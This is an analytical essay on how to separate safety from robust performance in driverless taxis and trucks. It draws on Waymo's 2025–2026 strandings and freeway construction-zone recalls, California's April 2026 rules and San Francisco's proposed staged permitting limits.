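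Their evidence is fairly limited. They listed nearly 30 reasons for a vehicle to stop and worked through five of them in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. The risk levels in their diagrams are illustrative, and they studied private cars rather than fleets. But one plausible case, such as a car stopped in a motorway lane, is enough to show that a minimal risk condition can be unsafe.

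They also cite a proposal to judge these stops by how often they happen, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves them. If the stops are independent, the three can be multiplied:

injury crashes per million miles = f × T × h,

where f is the number of stops in a traffic lane per million miles, T is the average length of a stop in hours, and h is the number of injury crashes per hour of standing there. Suppose a fleet makes ten such stops per million miles, each lasting 20 minutes. If a stopped car on a city street causes one injury crash in 1,000 hours, the stops add about 0.003 injury crashes per million miles. With one crash in ten hours, as in the motorway example, they add 0.33. That would be half of the 0.67 injury crashes per million miles that Waymo reports from all causes.

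The same failure rate can therefore be trivial for safety on one road and serious on another. A company can also reduce the danger without making its cars fail less often. By the formula, cutting each motorway stop from 20 minutes to two would reduce the added crashes from 0.33 to 0.033 per million miles.

Kröger and Brettin suggest a stricter remedy, keeping vehicles off any road where a stop would be unacceptable, even if they can drive well there. For example, if a fleet's cars made an unplanned stop once every 10,000 miles, one in 5,000 crossings of a two-mile bridge with no hard shoulder would end in a stop on the bridge. At 1,000 crossings a day, that would happen every five days on average. Excluding the bridge would prevent those stops, but the company would have to refuse or reroute 1,000 trips a day. If it kept the bridge open, its safety case would need a limit on how often the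 cars stop there. The objection is therefore correct for such a road, where safety requires reliability.

### Cars that stopped when they should have gone

The best-documented case of driverless cars stopping in large numbers is the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, when Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of the cars were waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could pass a dark traffic light.

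This was first a failure of performance, because the cars were not robust enough to handle dark traffic signals without help, which did not always come quickly. Whether it was also a failure of safety depends on where each car was. A taxi that blocked a junction an ambulance needed may have put a patient at risk, but one waiting in a queue that would have held it up anyway endangered nobody.

A stop that is acceptable for one car can also be unacceptable when many cars make it at once. Kröger and Brettin point out that a hard shoulder may not have room for several vehicles. Other drivers can steer around one taxi waiting at a junction, but four taxis could block it. Cars with the same software are likely to hesitate at the same kind of junction, and during a power cut they all do so at around the same time. The multiplication above would understate this danger, because it treats each stop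 as a separate event.

Dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. This was the second mass stranding within seven months, so it is hard to regard the one in December as a freak event.

The clearest examples of a stopped car endangering people it never touches involve emergency crews. During the power cut, first responders had to move immobilised cars in at least four incidents, or about one for every 400 long stops. The city's fire department had reported 74 incidents by August 2023. Nobody had proved that any of them injured a person, but such an injury would be hard to detect.

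Suppose each of the 74 incidents delayed a crew by two minutes, that one emergency in 50 was so urgent that the delay mattered, and that it then added 5 percentage points to someone's chance of dying. The expected number of deaths would be

74 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.074.

The chance of no deaths would be more than 90 per cent, and if one occurred, investigators might not be able to attribute it to the taxi. The absence of a proven injury is therefore weak evidence that these stops are harmless, although most of them probably hurt nobody, judging by the same figures.

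One way to separate safety from performance is to imagine that the car had ended its trip at the same moment but stopped beside the kerb. The passenger would still be stranded, so the performance failure would remain. If the danger would have disappeared, the safety failure lay in where the car stopped. This test doesn't work for the bridge, where there is no kerb to stop beside.

### Waymo's freeway failures in 2026

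In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had driven into freeway lanes closed for construction. One car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It attributed the problem to software that failed to recognise construction zones, or that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, a car could enter a closed lane while avoiding another hazard.

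In June, Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The recall report says Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, while Hubbard dates the gradual return to the end of July. Both could be right if the cars returned to freeways before most passengers could use them there.

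The new software did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

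The police manoeuvre is called a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that officers turn on their lights and weave slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass, usually to give crews time to clear debris or a crash ahead. Drivers who have never seen one tend to work out that they should stay back. Hogan doubts that the Waymo would have hit anyone, because the cars avoid obstacles well, but he points out that it could have ended up on a road that workers or police believed was closed. People step into a closed lane because they trust the closure, so a car that ignores it removes their main protection even if its sensors are excellent.

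On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the later recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November. In all, Waymo counted 11 such events between 1 October and 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced this on 17 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to the company's permits for both public service and driverless testing. The department said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling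 incidents* (2026) reports that the department also noted this had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations before they can return.

Waymo then suspended freeway driving elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had operated on freeways: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service on ordinary streets continued. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

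On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo's only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix. The other concerns junctions where a police officer or someone else directs traffic by hand. Waymo had already completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

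### How much Waymo's reply proves

Waymo replied that the incidents on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and later said the same of all the closed-lane events in the November recall. A regulator should treat a near miss differently from a death, but 11 events are too few to show that the behaviour is safe. Even if each event had carried a 24 per cent chance of a collision, Waymo would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of having none. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because cars that follow each other through the same gap in the cones are not independent tests.

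The reply also does not cover the second recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall came after a collision. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view.

Waymo's crash record is far better than that of human drivers, but it does not settle the matter either, because its human benchmark leaves out freeways. The published counts give little sign that the June software made a large difference. Waymo listed 13 entries into construction zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 entries into closed lanes in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet was larger by autumn, and Waymo has not said how many freeway miles it drove in each period, so the rate per mile may have fallen. Both periods also begin with known incidents,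 so they are a poor sample of the year.

Fifteen of those 24 entries happened on just three days. When one Waymo misreads a line of cones, the next may well make the same mistake, whereas a second human driver would probably read the cones correctly. A road crew could therefore face several Waymos in one night.

This safety failure became a performance failure for passengers, who could not take freeway trips in California for between 18 and 29 per cent of the year up to 5 December. Counted from 19 May, the first pause lasted 37 days if freeway service returned on 25 June, or 73 if it returned at the end of July. The second had lasted 24 days by 5 December.

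### Which property failed in each case

Waymo's cars have kept going when they should have stopped around school buses as well as on freeways. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that could let a car set off again while a school bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

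NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall of cars that, on faster roads, slowed down but did not stop when they detected a lane that might be too flooded to cross. Continuing may take the passengers into deep water, but stopping in a fast lane invites a crash from behind, so avoiding one mistake can lead to the other.

| Case | What the car did wrong | Which property failed at the time |
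|---|---|---|
| Cars waiting at dark traffic lights, December 2025 | Stopped when it should have gone | Performance, and also safety where the stop put someone at risk |
| Cars in the way of fire crews, San Francisco, by August 2023 | Mostly stopped or stayed in the wrong place | Safety, and usually performance |
| School buses, recall of December 2025 | Went when it should have stayed stopped | Safety |
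| Flooded lanes, recall of May 2026 | Went when it should have stopped | Safety, and performance if the car got stuck |
| Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026 | Went when it should have stopped or kept out | Safety |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Went when it should have held back | Safety |
| Officer directing traffic, recall of November 2026 | Went when it should have stayed stopped | Safety |

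A car that drives through a closed lane may well deliver its passenger on time. That ride and the one in the taxi that set off too early beside a school bus would both count as successes if completed trips were the only measure. Yet both cars endangered other people while doing what their passengers had paid for, which is strong evidence for treating safety and robust performance as separate properties.

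The stops make safety and robust performance harder to separate, but even in these cases the two did not always fail together. Many of the 1,593 stops during the power cut probably delayed people without endangering them, although the public data do not show how many.

### Three ways to treat a dangerous stop

Koopman and Widen propose widening the definition of safety to cover losses to society, including a blocked street. This would be useful in practice, since a company could no longer call a day of stalled traffic safe just because nobody was hurt, and an official whose duties covered only safety would have grounds to act.

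The drawback is that "safety" would then cover very different events. On a simple count, the power cut would look 66 times as bad as all 24 recorded entries into closed freeway lanes. But a worker behind cones with a car approaching is in far more danger than a driver stuck in a queue. Koopman avoids this problem by setting a separate limit for each kind of loss. The company then has to measure injuries and blocked roads separately anyway, so calling both "safety" adds little.

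A second approach keeps the established definition of safety, which concerns harm to people, and lists bad stops among the hazards. Engineers would include "stationary in a traffic lane" in the same hazard analysis as "fails to detect a pedestrian", and estimate how often it happens, where and for how long, and who could be hurt. The definition already covers these stops because they can cause physical harm, such as injuries in a rear-end crash or a death because an ambulance was delayed. A stop at the kerb would normally not be listed as a hazard.

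This approach answers most of the objection by allowing that some performance failures are dangerous without treating all of them as dangerous. But a company could estimate the indirect harm as close to zero, because nobody can prove that a particular delay killed someone. The remedy is to count every obstruction of an emergency vehicle as a breach, even when nobody is injured, as a company might count late detections of pedestrians.

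The third option treats blocked roads as a public cost, like congestion. Suppose a stalled taxi blocks a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, and nobody can get around it. In ten minutes, 100 vehicles arrive and wait an average of five minutes each. If an hour of delay is worth $20 per vehicle, the stop costs other people about $167, not counting the time the queue takes to clear. A two-minute stop would hold up 20 vehicles for an average of one minute each and cost about $7. The cost rises with the square of the duration, so a flat fee per stop would be too high for short stops or too low for long ones.

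Such a charge would make companies count the delays they cause other people. A remote assistant's time may cost Waymo a few dollars per stop, but the company pays nothing for the delay to people waiting behind the car. If it had to pay for that delay, it would have a reason to employ more remote staff or send technicians sooner, even when its passengers were willing to wait. Human drivers who break down also block roads, so a fair scheme would either charge them too or charge driverless fleets only for the amount by which they block roads more than human drivers do.

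A fee is the wrong way to deal with stops that could kill someone, because a company with enough money could decide that holding up a fire engine was worth the fee. The second approach therefore suits stops that could injure people, and the third suits the much more common stops that only waste people's time. A stop can also change from one kind to the other. A taxi stalled in a narrow street may be only a nuisance until a fire engine turns into the street five minutes later, and the remote operator cannot know in advance that it will.

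## What counts as acceptable for deployment

Before a company runs vehicles without drivers, someone has to weigh the evidence on both safety and performance. One method is to set a separate minimum for each and require the fleet to meet both. Another is to combine them into a single score, so that a fleet can make up for more injuries by abandoning fewer trips, and vice versa.

### Separate minimums or a single score

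The two methods can rank the same fleets differently. The table below compares four invented taxi fleets. To meet the minimums, a fleet must have at most 2 injury crashes per million miles and complete at least 97 per cent of its trips. The single score is the total cost of injury crashes and failed trips over a million miles, or 200,000 five-mile trips. Each failed trip costs $50, and the last two columns use different costs for an injury crash.

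| Fleet | Injury crashes per million miles | Trips completed | Meets both minimums? | Total cost at $200,000 per injury crash | Total cost at $1 million per injury crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 98% | Yes | $0.40 million | $1.20 million |
| Borderline | 1.9 | 97% | Yes | $0.68 million | $2.20 million |
| Timid | 0.5 | 90% | No | $1.10 million | $1.50 million |
| Bold | 3 | 99.9% | No | $0.61 million | $3.01 million |

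If an injury crash costs $200,000, Bold ranks second, ahead of Borderline, even though Bold has over 50 per cent more injury crashes and fails the safety minimum. If the cost is $1 million, Bold drops to last and Timid rises from last to second.

Separate minimums for safety and performance have the same appeal as the separate safety constraints discussed earlier. A vehicle cannot make up for injuring pedestrians by being punctual, and nobody has to decide how many abandoned trips are as bad as one injury.

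But the minimums in the table don't distinguish Steady from Borderline, and they give a company that has passed no reason to improve. They also exclude Timid, the safest of the four. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's benchmark, so if Timid's passengers went back to human drivers, there would be about three more injury crashes for every million miles they travelled. Minimums also involve an exchange rate between safety and completed trips, though it is less visible than in a single score. A regulator who requires 97 per cent of trips to be completed instead of 90 has implicitly decided that the extra completed trips are worth keeping Timid off the road.

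A score helps engineers choose between two acceptable designs, but minimums are better for deciding which designs are acceptable.

### Koopman's baseline

Koopman's *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* combines the two methods. He criticises companies that say safety comes first, because they cannot mean it literally. Few people would pay $1,000 for a driverless ride that was slightly safer than a $20 ride with a human driver, and no chief executive would deliberately bankrupt a company by overspending on safety.

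Instead, he wants companies to commit to a baseline of safety requirements that they meet "no matter what", and to be honest about whether they meet them. Like the constraints described earlier, these requirements would cover blocked fire engines and broken traffic rules as well as injuries. Once a company meets the baseline, it can reasonably weigh further safety improvements against profit and other goals.

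If the baseline were 2 injury crashes per million miles, Bold could not operate, however punctual it was. Borderline could, and its owner would be free to spend the next year's budget on completing more trips instead of preventing more crashes. Before its first driverless launch, Aurora similarly required a complete safety case but treated its figure for loads that needed no support as an estimate.

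However, a company may abandon the baseline when it is short of money if no one else enforces it. Koopman himself writes that a company's survival inevitably takes priority over its internal safety goals, and that the consequences of cutting corners, such as a recall, may not come until after the next funding round. This is a strong reason for someone outside the company to enforce the baseline.

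### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether a new version of its system is ready. Favarò and colleagues present all twelve as evidence about whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. The table's last column is an interpretation that separates criteria about harm to people from those about competent driving.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
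| System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse | Harm |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could break in, and how serious the results could be | Harm |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement | Competence |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the system avoids crashes in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive driver | Both |
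| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers | Harm |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slowing | Both |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Competence |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Both |
| High severity assessment | Performance in situations that could seriously injure someone | Harm |
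| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result | Harm |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and whether staff resolve them on time | Harm |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear once the cars are in service | Harm |

Waymo's criterion for impeded progress comes closest to setting a minimum for robust performance. It sets target rates for stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles, and cars that staff have to recover from somewhere other than a depot. Waymo also estimates how much these events add to the crash rate. But a car that ends a trip early, lets its passenger out at the kerb and drives to its next job may not count as stranded, because nobody has to retrieve it.

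Waymo leaves the rest of the service to commercial judgement. None of the criteria covers waiting times, fares or comfort, and none sets a minimum share of ride requests that the cars must accept. Waymo could therefore make a release meet all twelve criteria by declining difficult trips.

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after seeing the results. The person responsible for each method writes a report on the release, a committee of senior technical and managerial staff makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. Waymo does not combine the results into a single number, and no criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release.

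The board also decides how many miles the fleet may drive with the new release, how to divide those miles among cities, and how quickly to introduce it. For example, the board might allow a release one million miles before the next review. Even if the release were as dangerous as the average human driver, with 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, we would expect it to cause only about 0.2 such crashes over those miles. The cap also limits how many rides Waymo can sell, so setting it is the board's most direct trade-off between safety and business interests.

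Waymo does not publish its targets in the paper, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are. The paper says the industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* notes that companies have no shared method for deciding when a system is ready. That is a fair reason not to propose targets for everyone, but a weak reason for Waymo to withhold its own. Because the board judges the results as a whole, strong results on one criterion might also offset weak results on another, as they would in a single score. Waymo presumably put its June 2026 software through this review, yet its cars were driving into closed freeway lanes again that autumn.

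### California's rules of April 2026

California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

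California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets truck companies drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 required miles in other states if they file the reports California requires. Aurora's driverless miles in Texas could therefore cover most of the second stage. A company's application must describe its safety case and include its records of collisions, hard braking and immobilisations from the past year.

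Tests over these distances measure performance better than safety. A car that drove as well as the average human by Waymo's benchmark would have an 83 per cent chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car with twice the injury crash rate would still have a 69 per cent chance. But if a car needed a retrieval every 5,000 miles, the same test would produce about ten retrievals, enough to estimate the rate roughly.

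Before approving deployment, the California DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The 2023 Cruise crash, in which the car dragged a pedestrian it had already hit, fits the phrase "exacerbating injury". The rules set no maximum rate of crashes or immobilisations.

While the rules were still in draft, San Francisco's transport agency objected that without metrics or thresholds, safety cases could prove "ineffectual in actual practice" (SFMTA, 2025). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV responds to comments on the safety case by saying that no single overarching safety standard exists for these systems, so companies should explain which standards and methods they used. This avoids writing a bad threshold into law, but it means that two companies with very different records could both pass.

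The department also says it stopped collecting disengagement reports because they included precautionary and routine interventions, and so offered little insight into safety. Companies now report system failures, which are malfunctions that prevent the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies with deployment permits file quarterly reports on these failures, immobilisations and miles driven. The department can therefore calculate how often a fleet's vehicles get stuck, but it has not said what rate is acceptable.

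The rules are more precise about emergencies. Since July 2026, makers of light driverless vehicles have had to certify that remote staff will answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated phone line and through a voice link at the vehicle. Staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the crew directs or let the crew move it. If officials declare an area off limits, the company must order its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

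These time limits are performance requirements, and the state imposed them where a company's poor service would delay someone else's urgent work. But the rules do not require companies to report regularly how often they meet the 30-second limit, although SFMTA had asked for monthly figures.

If something goes wrong, the California DMV can restrict a fleet's size, area, hours, road types or weather conditions, or require a person on board, instead of suspending the whole permit. It can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, which its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a condition with a "substantial likelihood" of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The November 2026 ban on Waymo's freeway driving did not stop its service on ordinary streets. Restrictions like this make minimum standards less all-or-nothing, because a company that fails on one kind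 of road can keep operating where its cars do well.

### San Francisco's staged proposal

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), another local agency, proposed the kind of numerical limits the state left out. Its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) divides deployment into five stages, beginning with tests that use a safety driver. The first driverless stage is an evening pilot, mainly in quiet neighbourhoods and at no more than 25 miles an hour. Later stages allow more cars, higher speeds, longer hours and busier districts.

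To move up, a company must stay within limits on eight measures. Three count deaths, injuries, and collisions that only damage property. The other five count obstructions of emergency crews, disengagements, stops of more than two minutes, stops of more than 15 minutes, and retrievals. SFCTA classifies all eight as safety metrics, although most of the last five are closer to performance measures. The table converts some of the limits into miles per event.

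| Stage to enter | Miles required first | Maximum cars per 250,000 residents | Miles per two-minute stop | Miles per retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless pilot | 2 million with a safety driver | 50 | 200 | 14,000 |
| Commercial 1 | 1 million driverless | 100 | 600 | 33,000 |
| Commercial 2 | 2 million driverless | 500 | 4,000 | 250,000 |
| Commercial 3 | 5 million driverless | 1,000 | 8,000 | 500,000 |

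Between the pilot and the last stage, the maximum fleet grows twentyfold and the limit on two-minute stops becomes 40 times as strict. Even if each car drove twice as far, the limit would allow the full fleet no more stops in total than the pilot. This makes sense for a city, which has to cope with every stalled car on its streets, however unlikely any one passenger's ride is to stall.

The final limit would be hard to meet. Waymo's cars in California stop for remote assistance about once every 200 miles, so no more than one in 40 of those stops could last over two minutes in a traffic lane. The 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut are as many as the limit would allow in almost 13 million miles.

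#### A simulated company

SFCTA tested its proposal on an imaginary company called Omicron, because real companies do not report enough data. Omicron started its driverless pilot in October 2023 and had a minor collision the next month. It had driven only 309,000 driverless miles by the end of the quarter, so a single collision gave it a rate of 324 collisions per 100 million miles, above the limit of 132. The regulator placed Omicron on provisional status, and its rate did not fall below the limit until May 2024.

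Omicron may have been unlucky. A fleet that had such collisions at exactly the permitted rate would have a one-in-three chance of having at least one within 309,000 miles. The problem is worse for deaths, because a single death would put a company over the limit until it had driven about 75 million miles. SFCTA deals with this by letting the regulator consider the circumstances if it justifies its decision in writing.

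Omicron entered the second commercial stage in January 2025 and could have moved to the last stage as early as that October. The fleet was meeting its limits on harm, but it was still making too many two-minute stops to meet the minimum for performance, so it had to wait until April 2027.

Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what the extra driving would have replaced. Suppose an earlier promotion had let Omicron drive another half a million miles a month for those 18 months, replacing human drivers who injured people at the permitted rate of 75 per 100 million miles. Omicron's rate was about 51. The delay would then have prevented roughly 1,300 long stops but allowed about two extra injuries. Someone who thinks an injury is worse than 650 long stops should have let Omicron expand. But if the extra miles had replaced bus journeys, or trips that nobody would otherwise have made, the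 delay might have prevented injuries as well as stops.

#### The limits on harm

SFCTA took its limits on collisions, injuries and deaths from national statistics and describes them as placeholders, which would need a lot of work. Through June 2026, Waymo had about 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, 82 per cent fewer than human drivers on the same streets. If those crashes injured an average of 1.2 people each, the rate would be about 81 injuries per 100 million miles, and Waymo would still fail the limit of 75.

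This would happen because the national figure lacks the adjustments for location and under-reporting that Waymo makes to its human benchmark. SFCTA acknowledges both problems and suggests using local rates. The example supports California's caution about writing numbers into law, but it does not show that numerical limits are a bad idea. A regulator could set a local limit, count injuries the same way for autonomous vehicles and human drivers, and revise the figure every year.

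### Who should set each bar

Customers are well placed to judge failures that affect only them. A freight company can refuse to pay for late loads, and a passenger whose taxi often fails to finish trips can use another service. If a regulator also set a minimum trip completion rate, it could remove a cheap or unusually safe service that some customers would have accepted. The UK's test of a careful and competent driver is about safety, so a taxi that pulled over safely every few miles might well pass it.

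Passengers can only choose well if they know how a service performs, and a new passenger has no way to find out how many trips it abandons. Regulators could solve this by making companies publish their completion rates, all calculated the same way, without setting a minimum rate. The case for a minimum is stronger where passengers have no real alternative, for example if a city replaced its night buses with driverless taxis.

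People outside the vehicle cannot switch to a competitor. In a December 2025 letter, SFMTA (2025) describes firefighters who reached an overturned car near a freeway ramp and found as many as five or six driverless cars stopped nearby. The firefighters could not tell from outside whether those cars would stay still, so they had to build barriers to protect themselves and the injured. During official motorcades, police have had to park a motorcycle in front of each driverless car to stop it from moving. Passengers' choice of taxi company will not reduce these burdens on public services.

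The city has also waited up to 90 minutes for a company's staff to reach stuck cars. Firefighters and police officers sometimes move the cars, and SFMTA objects to their acting as "valets" at taxpayers' expense. The state's rules require someone to answer an emergency crew's call within 30 seconds but set no deadline for a technician to arrive. By the earlier estimate for a blocked lane, a 90-minute stop would cost other people about $13,500, compared with about $7 for a two-minute stop. A deadline for clearing the road would therefore help the public more than a limit that counts every stop equally, however long it lasts.

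Customers can decide how much inconvenience to accept from an autonomous vehicle when it affects only them. Regulators should set the limits once the vehicle takes up road space or emergency workers' time that other people need.

Whether the Timid fleet is acceptable depends largely on where its cars stop when they abandon a trip, which they do on one trip in ten, or once every 50 miles. If they always stopped at the kerb, a regulator would have little reason to ban the fleet, since it has the fewest injury crashes of the four and its passengers can travel another way. But if one in every 160 abandoned trips left a car in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, the fleet would reach San Francisco's proposed limit of one such stop per 8,000 miles.
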